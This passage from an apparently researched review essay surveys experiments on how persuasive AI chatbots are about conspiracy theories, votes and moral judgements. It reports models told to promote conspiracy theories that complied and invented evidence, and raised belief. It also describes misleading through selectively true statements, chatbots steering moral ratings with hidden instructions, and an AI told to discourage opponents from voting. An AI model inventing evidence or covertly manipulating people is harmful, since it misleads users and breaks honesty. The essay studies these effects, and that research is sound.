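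In two other experiments the label did matter, and the AI label was less persuasive. In *Artificial Influence?*, 1,690 Americans with a false or unsupported belief talked to the same chatbot, believing it was ChatGPT, an expert or a fellow survey respondent. The expert label reduced their certainty more than the fellow-respondent label did, but the ChatGPT label had no significant advantage over the fellow-respondent label.

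Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, had expected an AI label to help because they thought people would fear losing face less in front of a machine. Their final sample was 554 British and American opponents of COVID-19 vaccination who believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Belief fell by about 8 points more than in the control group when participants knew their partner was an AI, and by about 14 points more when they thought it was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. Participants also judged the supposed human to be more neutral.

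The size of that gap is uncertain because the researchers excluded 87 people who had doubted that their partner was human, and those who remained in the human group may have been unusually easy to convince. Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from the earlier null finding because people are warier of AI when the subject is health, or because attitudes to chatbots have worsened since then. The experiments don't settle which explanation is right, but none of the three shows an advantage for AI over a human expert.

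The most direct evidence on trust comes from an experiment that deliberately damaged the AI's reputation. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed towards sources from the opposing political side. The strongest version of this message included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a leading politician from the opposing party.

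Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less (margin of error 16% to 40%). Participants who read this warning wrote more and argued back more, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention. Most of the effect remained after a direct attack on the source, but the warning DiGiuseppe and Robison tested took only a moment to read. People who have heard for years that a source belongs to the enemy might react more strongly or refuse to talk to it.

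These experiments suggest that trust changes the size of the effect but is not its main cause. The evidence explanation is the best supported of the four. In principle, a human with the same facts should do about as well as an AI, though few people could have those facts ready for any theory a stranger might name.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

Debunking experiments can't show whether the evidence has to be true, because the model argues against theories that are nearly all false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) therefore randomly assigned the model to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant had named. Its four experiments included 3,996 Americans, who were unsure about the theory they named and rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories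 as false and 2% as true.

Starting with unsure people makes the comparison fair, since they have room to move either way and the same kind of person hears each side. But it also means these experiments provide little evidence about entrenched beliefs. Someone firmly convinced that the moon landing wasn't a hoax might be much harder to persuade that it was than someone who has never thought about it.

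In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against, a difference that could be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. It followed the instruction to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, so its safeguards had almost no effect here.

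Participants in these two experiments rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger, its information as newer and its manner as less adversarial than the debunking model's, and they saw it as no more biased. Part of the reason may be that they already found the theory somewhat plausible, so the debunking model had to contradict them. In the first experiment, people's trust in AI also rose more after the model had misled them than after it had debunked the theory. Their impressions of the conversation would therefore not have warned them that they were being misled.

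In the first two experiments, the fact-check rated about a quarter of the promoting model's supporting claims as false. Belief still rose by 11 or 12 points in the 25% of conversations with the most accurate claims. True statements can mislead when a speaker leaves out context, which psychologists call paltering. For example, in 1962 American military leaders proposed staging attacks to justify an invasion of Cuba. A model arguing that the government carried out the September 11 attacks could mention this without adding that President Kennedy's administration rejected the plan.

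The third experiment also instructed the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims made in support of the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the average rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points. Debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points, almost as much as before. The researchers did not preregister this experiment separately, so they describe its results as exploratory, but the difference between the effects of promoting and debunking the theories is large.

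Some of that difference arose because the model stopped promoting the theory. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, it made no real attempt. Often it began to set out accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. Where it did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the effect that ordinary GPT-4o had without the instruction to be accurate. Having to be accurate therefore makes the model less persuasive when it argues for something false, with little effect when it argues for something true, but it doesn't prevent the model from misleading people with true statements.

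In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues allowed four of the most advanced models of the time to invent evidence. When told to promote the theories, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. When told to debunk them, they lowered it by 17, 19 and 25 points respectively. Between 41% and 89% of the claims these models made in favor of the theories were false.

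GPT-5.2, by contrast, tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was instructed to. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused outright in 15.6%. Belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. A capable model can therefore resist this kind of instruction, but the results for the other three show that this resistance isn't automatic. A model's successors may also behave differently.

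### What it means to say that evidence works

Invented evidence can work because a listener can rarely check it on the spot. Suppose one person hears that the Apollo flag had a rod along its top edge to hold it out, and another hears that a laboratory has found mind-altering chemicals in rainwater. Both claims are specific and bear directly on a conspiracy theory, but only the first is true. Neither listener is foolish to become more or less confident in the theory, since people learn most of what they know by taking someone's word for it.

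*Just the Facts* is therefore good evidence that many believers respond to reasons, including people whom psychologists had expected to defend their theories no matter what. It doesn't show that people can tell good reasons from bad ones during a conversation. Almost every claim that the fact-checker examined in the 2024 experiment was true, but this was due to the model and the theories under discussion. GPT-4 Turbo had plenty of accurate material to use against those theories, and its instructions did not encourage it to make things up.

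This weakens the hope that a persuasive AI would tend to lead people towards the truth. Whoever writes the model's instructions has a lot of influence over which way it argues, and a ruler with that power could use the same kind of conversation to strengthen an ideology. A model that reliably made only accurate claims would be less useful for this, though it could still help through the selection of which true things to mention.

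Truth did have some advantages in these experiments. Debunking produced more large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Participants started at about 55 on average, which left slightly more room to fall than to rise, but that probably accounts for only part of the gap. An accurate rebuttal may also sometimes include a fact that settles the matter, while an argument for a false theory can only include claims that appear to.

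People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one against it rose by 22. Claude and Grok, which had raised private belief by more than 20 points, increased supportive posts by only about 9 points, which could be due to chance. Perhaps people want better grounds for a claim before they share it publicly. If so, false beliefs gained this way might spread less than the changes in private belief suggest.

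Debunking a theory showed its clearest advantage over promoting one when the claims were checked. After each conversation that promoted a theory, participants were told that the AI might have used false information, and a second model rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the study. One participant in the second experiment had gone from 49 to 99 on the theory that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour, and finished at 10 after the correction. In the fourth experiment, participants who had heard a debunking went through the same kind of check and kept their new doubts.

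These corrections took place under very favourable conditions. They came within minutes, before the new belief had time to settle, and the researchers told participants that they had probably heard falsehoods. Outside a study, someone misled by an AI gets no such notice. They might ask a second AI, but its answers would be just as hard to check, and nothing in these experiments suggests that people would notice if both were wrong.

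## Shifting political opinions and votes

Some political disputes are purely factual, such as whether fraud decided the 2020 US election. But most policy opinions and nearly all votes depend on values too, so someone who prefers one presidential candidate to another may not be mistaken about anything.

Researchers have the model argue for one side or the other and measure how far people move in that direction, because they can't score a political conversation by whether it brings people closer to the truth. People may also be harder to move, since a preference for a candidate rests on many considerations. A voter can concede a point about taxes and still prefer the candidate because of immigration or abortion.

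### Three elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments during national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, people rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump) and named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them. They then had a three-round conversation with an AI randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

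| Election | Candidates | People | Gap between the two groups' final ratings, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris and Trump | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre | 766 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Poland, 2025 | Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki | 523 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |

The Canadian and Polish rows count only people who had the standard conversation. Another 764 Canadians and 1,595 Poles had altered versions.

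These gaps separate people who heard opposite arguments, so each AI accounts for only part of the difference. In Canada, the average rating moved 4.6 points towards Carney in one group and 5.2 towards Poilievre in the other. In replies to reviewers published with *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues describe the Canadian and Polish effects as similar in size to those of conspiracy debunking. That comparison is generous, because the debunking figures measure the difference from a control group that heard no argument about the belief.

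In all three countries, the AI changed ratings more among people who had favoured the other candidate than among those who already favoured the candidate it argued for. This is partly because someone who starts at 98 out of 100 for Trump can move only 2 points further towards him but has plenty of room to move towards Harris.

### From ratings to votes

The same average shift in ratings can change some votes or none, depending on how many people start near the midpoint. Suppose two groups of 100 Trump supporters talk with a pro-Harris AI, and everyone's rating falls by 4 points on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump). In the first group, everyone starts at 95 and ends at 91, so nobody's vote changes. In the second, 80 people start at 95 and 20 start at 52. Those 20 end at 48, slightly favoring Harris. If they vote accordingly, Trump loses 20 votes and Harris gains 20.

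Lin and colleagues asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. In the United States, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a pro-Harris conversation, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after a pro-Trump one. In Canada and Poland, among people who had not initially supported the AI's candidate, the share choosing that candidate rose by about 10 points. The first round of the Polish election had other candidates, so some of the Polish participants in this group may have had little attachment to either of the main two.

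The American AI also had instructions to encourage its candidate's supporters to vote and to discourage opponents from voting. Supporters' stated likelihood of voting rose by about 2.5 points, even though most had already put it at 100%. The attempt to discourage opponents had no detectable effect.

All of these are stated intentions. To avoid influencing the election, the researchers told American participants the purpose of the study before election day, so they could not study real votes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) provides some evidence on behaviour. AI models tried to persuade British adults to support political causes, and the conversations had sizeable effects on actions such as signing a real petition with their name and email address. But people can sign a petition in seconds, straight after the conversation, while voters have weeks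 to hear from the other side.

### A question people knew less about

The AI had much more influence on a less familiar question. In the week before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues studied 501 people's views on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise some psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 without an extreme view, those who heard the AI's case for the measure ended 22.7 points higher on a 0-to-100 scale of support than those who heard its case against it.

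People with extreme views either talked to an AI that argued against their position or were in a control group. Compared with controls, support rose by 14.8 points among the 99 strong opponents and fell by 5.6 points among the 209 strong supporters. The estimate for opponents is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 6 to 24 points, but even the lower end is larger than the effect in the presidential experiment.

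Opinions on drug legalisation in general moved in the same direction by 4 to 9 points, while opinions on cannabis did not detectably change. A likely reason is that most people had settled their view of cannabis long before. Many of those who strongly opposed the psychedelics measure had probably never heard a detailed case for it, so their opposition, though strong, was probably not entrenched.

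### What remained a month later

Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month after the presidential conversations, and 84% replied. To estimate how much of the effect lasted, they used each person's change right after the conversation to predict their change at follow-up. A coefficient of 1 would mean that all of the change had lasted, and 0 that none had. The coefficient for candidate ratings was 0.34, the basis for the claim that about a third of the effect lasted. If everyone who did not reply had returned to their original rating, it would be 0.25.

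This method can make an effect look more durable than it is. Ratings vary randomly from one occasion to the next, so two ratings measure a person's stable preference better than one. The rating taken after the conversation would therefore help predict the follow-up rating even if the AI's influence had vanished. The team's simulations supported the method but did not include this random variation in the first two ratings.

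Comparing the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups directly at follow-up avoids the problem. By this measure, the remaining effect was 26% of the original, or less than one point, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. People who had talked to the pro-Harris AI were still 3 percentage points more likely to choose Harris, but the pro-Trump AI had no remaining effect on votes for Trump. In the 2024 conspiracy experiment, by contrast, nearly all of the change remained after two months. One plausible reason for the difference is that voters keep hearing from both campaigns, while people rarely hear new arguments about conspiracy theories such as the faked moon landing.

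### Facts on both sides

In Canada and Poland, the researchers gave some participants a version of the AI that had to persuade without facts, evidence or reasoned argument. With this version, the gap between the two groups shrank from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. The pro-Nawrocki version moved Nawrocki's supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent. Removing the evidence from dialogues about conspiracy theories reduced the effect by a similar amount, about two-thirds.

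However, many of the AIs' factual claims were wrong, and more often when they argued for right-leaning candidates. Lin and colleagues had another AI system with internet access rate the accuracy of each message from 0 to 100. The pro-Trump AI's opening messages scored about 35 points lower on average than the pro-Harris AI's, although the gap narrowed to about 9 points by the end of the conversation. Both AIs were told to take a fact-based approach. Twelve other models showed the same imbalance when they wrote opening messages, and the AIs that argued for right-leaning candidates in Canada and Poland were also less accurate.

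To check whether the rating system was biased, the researchers showed 80 of its verdicts to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, whose average judgement agreed with every one. On a separate set of 207 news articles, its ratings also matched those of professional fact-checkers better than the fact-checkers matched one another. But a low score didn't always mean a statement was false. One message that praised Harris's transparency scored 0 largely because it was subjective and one-sided.

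Inaccuracy did not visibly make the AI more persuasive. The pro-Trump AI was no more persuasive than the pro-Harris one, and accurate conversations were about as persuasive as inaccurate ones. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not vary accuracy themselves.

### Compared with advertising

News coverage, such as Petrova's (2025) *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*, emphasised that chatbots often outperform television advertisements. Lin and colleagues told their reviewers, more cautiously, that their effects were "not that much larger" than those of advertisements, particularly in the American election. The comparison was also indirect, because the advertising results came from earlier studies of other people and other campaigns.

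*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes a randomized experiment with 5,267 people on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Some participants talked to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, others watched a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds, and a placebo group did neither. The chatbot and the advertisement had almost exactly the same effect.

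If a chatbot and an advertisement had the same effect per person, a campaign would usually do better with the advertisement, which takes under a minute and reaches people who never asked to see it. A chatbot needs someone willing to type replies for several minutes, and Lin and colleagues expect that getting opposing voters to do that will be a major challenge. Velez and colleagues instead slipped persuasion into other AI conversations over eight weeks, and political views hardly changed.

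### Knowing who the listener is

Unlike a television advertisement, a chatbot can adapt its arguments to each person. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes it more persuasive in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They paired 900 Americans with either GPT-4 or another participant for a ten-minute debate on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. A computer assigned each person a side. In some debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

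With this information, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the cases where the two differed. Its average advantage was 0.36 points on a five-point agreement scale. Without the information, GPT-4 had no significant advantage, and human opponents did no better with it. These opponents were ordinary survey participants, but AI also beat elite debaters in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

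The comparison makes GPT-4 look more persuasive than it was. In every other version of the debate, people tended to move toward the side they had just argued, so much of GPT-4's lead over humans came from the human debaters' failure to persuade their opponents. Salvi and colleagues measured opinions right after the debate but not later, so it is unknown whether the changes lasted.

Other experiments have found little benefit from personalisation. In Poland, Lin and colleagues told one version of the AI to use arguments that would appeal to voters in general, and it was about as persuasive as the standard version. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Generic text can still change opinions. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on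 policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) used written messages alone to shift people's views on polarised policies, including an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax. Personalisation may matter more for conspiracy theories, where each believer has their own evidence, than for elections, where millions of voters share the same few concerns.

### Deep canvassing

Campaigners developed deep canvassing for attitudes that facts seem unlikely to change. A volunteer has a long, personal conversation with a voter and encourages them to imagine another person's situation. INDY Week describes the best-known test, David Broockman and Josh Kalla's study of canvassing in Miami, where roughly one in ten people changed their attitudes towards transgender people after conversations of about ten minutes. The effects don't always last. In *Can deep canvassing promote anti-carceral attitudes*, canvassers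 increased support for jailing fewer people, and the effects were clear after a week but limited after six months.

Costello, Pennycook and colleagues used a language model as the canvasser in *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*. They randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk with it about either immigration or smartphones. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations and increased support for pro-immigration policies.

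An earlier version of the working paper, *Deep canvassing using AI*, reported that 30 to 40% of the effects remained five weeks later, in the middle of the 2024 election campaign. The change lasted reasonably well, but it was very small. If prejudice scores had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, the initial effect would be about 3 points, and about 1 point would remain. The Miami conversations seem to have had a larger effect, but they took place on doorsteps and concerned a different group, so the difference is weak evidence about whether humans are better than AI at reducing prejudice.

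### Firm partisans or people with weak views?

The American election experiment included committed voters, and those who opposed the AI's candidate moved toward that candidate on average. But the published averages don't show whether many firm partisans each moved a little or a few doubtful ones moved a lot.

Other results suggest that firm partisans changed their views least. Across the three elections, Lin and colleagues found smaller effects among people who were more involved in politics. In the United States, people who warmed slightly to the opposing candidate did so without the conversations changing feelings towards the Democratic or Republican parties. In Canada, by contrast, people who had talked to the pro-Poilievre AI rated his party about 4 points more warmly than those who had talked to the pro-Carney AI.

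The debate experiment provides limited evidence about strongly held opinions. Personalised GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage on the ten topics where opinions were strongest, but the estimate was positive and very imprecise. Salvi and colleagues also classed topics as strong or weak by how strongly a separate group of 60 people felt about them, so a participant debating a "strong" topic might not have had a strong opinion on it.

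Lin and colleagues suspect the American effect was so small because voters already knew a great deal about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. If so, political preferences differ in an important way from conspiracy beliefs, where previous exposure to counterarguments made little difference.

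## Shifting moral judgements

In the experiments on conspiracy theories and elections, much of the persuasion came from facts. A moral judgement can also rest on a factual mistake, such as a false belief about how farms treat animals, but people often agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about right and wrong. Psychologists dispute whether reasons produce moral judgements. If reasons don't, even a model that argues very well might change few minds.

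### Intuition and reasoning

Haidt (2001) argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* that a moral judgement usually starts as a quick gut reaction and that reasoning comes afterwards to justify it. Haidt's main example is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and feel closer as a result. Most people immediately say that this was wrong and then look for a reason. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception, or they mention emotional harm, which the story rules out. Many finally say that they can't explain why but just know it's wrong.

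Haidt uses the term "moral dumbfounding" for cases where people keep a moral judgement even though they can't give a reason for it. *Just wrong?* describes a test for this in which researchers rebut the common justifications one at a time and then offer people the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason".

Haidt's theory still leaves room for persuasion. He thinks people seldom reason their way to a new judgement alone, but that one person's words can prompt a new intuition in another. An AI model might therefore change moral judgements by describing a case differently, even if its logic had little effect.

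Haidt offered the theory as a plausible alternative, not an established fact, and some later work counts against its stronger versions. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, people who considered their reasons responded more to moral norms when they judged dilemmas. If reasons were only afterthoughts, thinking about them should make little difference to a judgement.

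The best evidence that argument can change moral judgements comes from university classrooms. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports an experiment that divided 1,332 philosophy students in California into two groups. One group read an article against eating factory-farmed meat and discussed it for 50 minutes, while the other did the same with an article about giving to charity. About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

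The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable change in purchases, because earlier studies had found that ethics professors behave no better than their colleagues.

The study has several weaknesses. Assignment to the groups was only partly random, and all the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians. A separate test using restaurant vouchers found no difference between the groups. Students' opinions were only weakly related to what they bought (a correlation of −0.13), so the change in opinion may not explain the change in purchases. Argument also didn't work on every topic. Students who read the case for charity were no more likely than the others to condemn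 spending on luxuries, and fewer of them planned to avoid it.

The same three researchers ran a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), with teaching assistants whose diets varied. Half of the students also watched graphic footage from factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no difference between students who saw the footage and those who did not. The share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 42%, while it stayed constant among students who had not taken the classes. Opinions therefore changed without shocking images, though the discussions may still have worked partly through emotion or social pressure.

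It is less clear how long such changes last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a similar experiment at Occidental College, where a class on the climate and health effects of meat reduced meat purchases from about 58% to 54%, but purchases returned to roughly their earlier level by the end of the academic year.

### Verdicts, principles and values

In the article on meat, the philosopher James Rachels argued that the pleasure of eating it does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. Most of the students probably already agreed that causing great suffering for a small pleasure is wrong. Those he convinced could apply that view to what they ate without changing their basic values.

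A verdict is a judgement about a particular case, while a principle is a general rule, such as that nobody may kill one person to save others. People can change a verdict because they learn a fact, notice a detail or spot an inconsistency, without changing their principles. They can also give up a principle because they find a better way to serve an ultimate value. The philosopher David Hume, whom Haidt quotes, thought that reason could not account for ultimate ends, which "recommend themselves entirely to the sentiments and affections of mankind".

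This distinction matters a great deal for a committed ruler, because an adviser might persuade the ruler that one prisoner deserves mercy, or even a thousand, without weakening the ruler's belief in the ideology that led to their imprisonment.

The two kinds of change also need different tests. If someone has adopted a new principle, it should affect their verdicts on cases that did not come up in the conversation. A new ultimate value should change the trade-offs they make in many areas of life for months or years.

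### Advice with and without an argument

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested whether a chatbot's moral advice needs an argument to influence people. They asked 1,269 people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Before answering, each person read advice from ChatGPT either for or against sacrificing one life to save five. The researchers removed the argument from some versions and attributed some to an unnamed "moral advisor".

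| Apparent source | Argument included? | Approved of pushing after advice to sacrifice one | Approved of pushing after advice not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |

The advice had a large effect, and adding an argument to it made no detectable difference. By contrast, removing the evidence from conversations about conspiracy theories cut their effect by about two-thirds. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find a dilemma so uncomfortable that they welcome any way out and come up with their reasons afterwards, much as Haidt proposed.

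That conclusion may not apply to better arguments. ChatGPT wrote the advice in December 2022, its argument was only a few sentences long, and participants could not reply to it. The researchers also excluded anyone who misremembered the advice or its source, and these people may have been the least influenced by it. Nobody gave an opinion beforehand, so the experiment shows how easily advice can sway people who are undecided, which is different from changing a view they already hold.

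### Five-minute conversations about strangers

For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Before talking to a chatbot, the participants rated eight misdeeds by strangers from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor work.

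Participants discussed four of the cases for five minutes each with a chatbot that had hidden instructions. If someone had rated a case above 5, the chatbot raised mitigating factors, such as pressure on the wrongdoer. If the rating was below 5, it drew attention to harms and duties. After each of the other four cases, participants chatted about a neutral topic, such as cats and dogs. They rated every case again right after the conversation, and 47 of them rated the cases again two weeks later.

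The chatbot shifted people's ratings in both directions. When it argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. This comparison includes only 26 people because the others had not rated any of the cases they discussed low enough to be included. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8.

Teng and colleagues report that the effects strengthened over the two weeks, but the evidence for this is poor. Ratings moved only about 0.2 points further in each direction, and the change was not statistically significant. The average rating of cases people had not discussed also fell by about 0.2 points over the same period.

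How much of the effect lasted is also unclear, because the chatbot usually pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, as regression to the mean would. The researchers checked for this using cases that people had initially rated above 5 but did not discuss. These ratings did not change significantly during the session, so the immediate effect seems real. But by the follow-up they had fallen, while ratings of the discussed cases had changed little, so the gap between the two narrowed. Some of the apparent persistence was therefore probably regression to the mean.

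Moral judgements can be unstable even when nobody is trying to change them. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), people rated the same dilemmas three times. Those who changed their rating between the first and second times were more likely to change it again by the third. Reflection or discussion accounted for only a small proportion of the changes.

The Hong Kong cases were particularly easy to rethink. In a pilot study, people's average confidence in their ratings of these cases was between 3.6 and 5.5 out of 9, so few participants are likely to have had entrenched views. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants did not notice the manipulation, but people can like a chatbot and still notice that its questions favour a particular answer.

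Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, but the effects on these ratings were weak and inconsistent. The ratings shifted slightly overall straight after the conversations, but this shift had disappeared two weeks later. People may have come to see an act as less wrong without wanting to treat the offender differently. Another possible explanation is that the chatbot's instructions mentioned only the immorality ratings. The experiment measured only people's verdicts on cases they had already rated, although the paper's title refers to moral values.

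### Models built to favour a moral outlook

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tried to change people's moral views more generally. They built two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm. The other argued from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.

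The researchers inferred each person's outlook from their answers to 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten of them, the act does enough good for a utilitarian to accept it, while a deontologist would reject it. In the other ten, the act does too little good, so both would reject it. If *A* is the share of acts a person rejects in the first ten and *B* the share in the other ten, the standard formulas for the two scores are:

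utilitarian score: *U* = *B* − *A*

deontological score: *D* = *A* / (1 − *U*)

Suppose someone rejects half of the harmful acts that do a lot of good and 90% of those that do little. Their *U* is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which measures how much the benefits affect their answers. Their *D* is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83, which estimates how often they reject harm when the benefits don't determine their answer.

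In the first experiment, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone, discussed all 20 with one of the models a week later, and answered them alone again two weeks after that. Immediately after the discussions, the deontological model's group had the higher average *D* (a standardised effect of 0.90), and the utilitarian model's group had the higher average *U* (0.98). Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, so more than half of each remained.

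Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the models' principles, but people may simply have remembered their conclusions about particular cases. The final test reused the 20 dilemmas they had discussed, so anyone who remembered those conclusions would score the same as someone who had adopted a new principle.

The second experiment is a better test because it included questions that the models had not discussed. The researchers assigned 274 Americans to one of the two models or to a control group that answered the dilemmas alone. Everyone then rated 11 imaginary policy proposals on topics including abortion rights, compulsory organ donation and the death penalty. The deontological model raised *D* by 0.77 standard deviations compared with the control group. Lyu and colleagues estimate that this increase lowered agreement with ten of the policies by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point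 scale. It also reduced people's stated willingness to vote for each of the 11. The utilitarian model raised *U*, but this had no detectable effect on opinions of any policy.

The estimates for the deontological model suggest that a conversation about moral dilemmas such as runaway trolleys can affect views on public policy, but these estimates are indirect. They combine the model's effect on *D* with the association between *D* and policy opinions. Only the effect on *D* comes from random assignment, so people with a high *D* may dislike the policies for some other reason. The researchers suggest that deontological thinking made people wary of approving anything new that might be wrong, which would explain the lower support for policies favoured by opposite political sides. They did not measure real votes or decisions, or check whether the policy opinions lasted.

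### A brief change in priorities

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values more directly. They asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner would prefer to stay. After each dilemma, participants read short descriptions of people with different goals and rated how similar they were to each person. The researchers used these ratings to compare how much participants valued personal goals, such as success and independence, with how much they valued social ones, such as caring for others and respecting tradition.

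Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models had instructions to help people think without recommending a choice or promoting any value. The other 50 read a fixed summary written by AI. On a scale from 1 to 6, priorities shifted towards personal goals by 0.31 to 0.43 points more in the conversation groups than in the summary group (*d* between 0.37 and 0.51), mainly because people gave more weight to achievement and power. Their unadjusted ratings of concern for others changed little.

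The shift had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. The typical session lasted less than half an hour, so the shift probably faded within minutes. Rahman and colleagues think the conversations briefly brought some values to mind without changing what people cared about in general. Even a brief shift matters if someone makes a decision before it fades.

The models weren't trying to change people's values, so this result doesn't show that values resist persuasion. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments that did try to change values, without AI, and found small to medium effects. In one study, the effects of a 30-minute exercise were still detectable four weeks later. A similar exercise led by a language model, with a follow-up several months later, would be a much better test of whether AI can change values. Even then, a change in how much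 weight someone gives to success would reveal little about commitments they refuse to trade at all.

### Judging strangers and judging oneself

Nearly all the AI experiments were about strangers or imaginary situations, so participants could change their minds without admitting they had done anything wrong. *Moral judgment as information processing* (2015) notes that most of the evidence for self-serving reasoning comes from people's judgements about themselves, such as how clever or healthy they are. A ruler asked to reconsider a political purge would be judging their own past conduct, and would have far more to lose than someone rating an unfair manager in Hong Kong.

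The classes on eating meat are a closer comparison, because they criticised something most of the students did. Purchases changed by several percentage points, but very few students seem to have become vegetarian. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) found an even wider gap between what people said and what they did. In three randomised experiments, a 20-minute film greatly increased people's intention to eat less meat, but they ate as much of it as before.

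## Beliefs tied to group identity

When a belief marks which side a person is on, giving it up can strain their relationships as well as hurt their pride. An American who stops thinking that fraud decided the 2020 election may have to disagree with their family, church and party. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, thinks the prospect of such conflict affects how people interpret evidence, through identity-protective reasoning.

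Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) argue in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* that one person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, so being wrong about it does them no harm. But they can lose trust, standing and even work if their friends consider their opinion wrong. It therefore makes sense for them to interpret the evidence in whatever way keeps them in agreement with their group. Kahan and colleagues think this happens with very few factual questions. Americans don't split along party lines over whether antibiotics work, for example.

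### The skin-cream experiment

In 2013, Kahan and colleagues showed 1,111 American adults a small table of results from an imaginary study. Some saw results on whether a new cream helped skin rashes, and others saw results on whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. Both versions used the same numbers, which were easy to misread.

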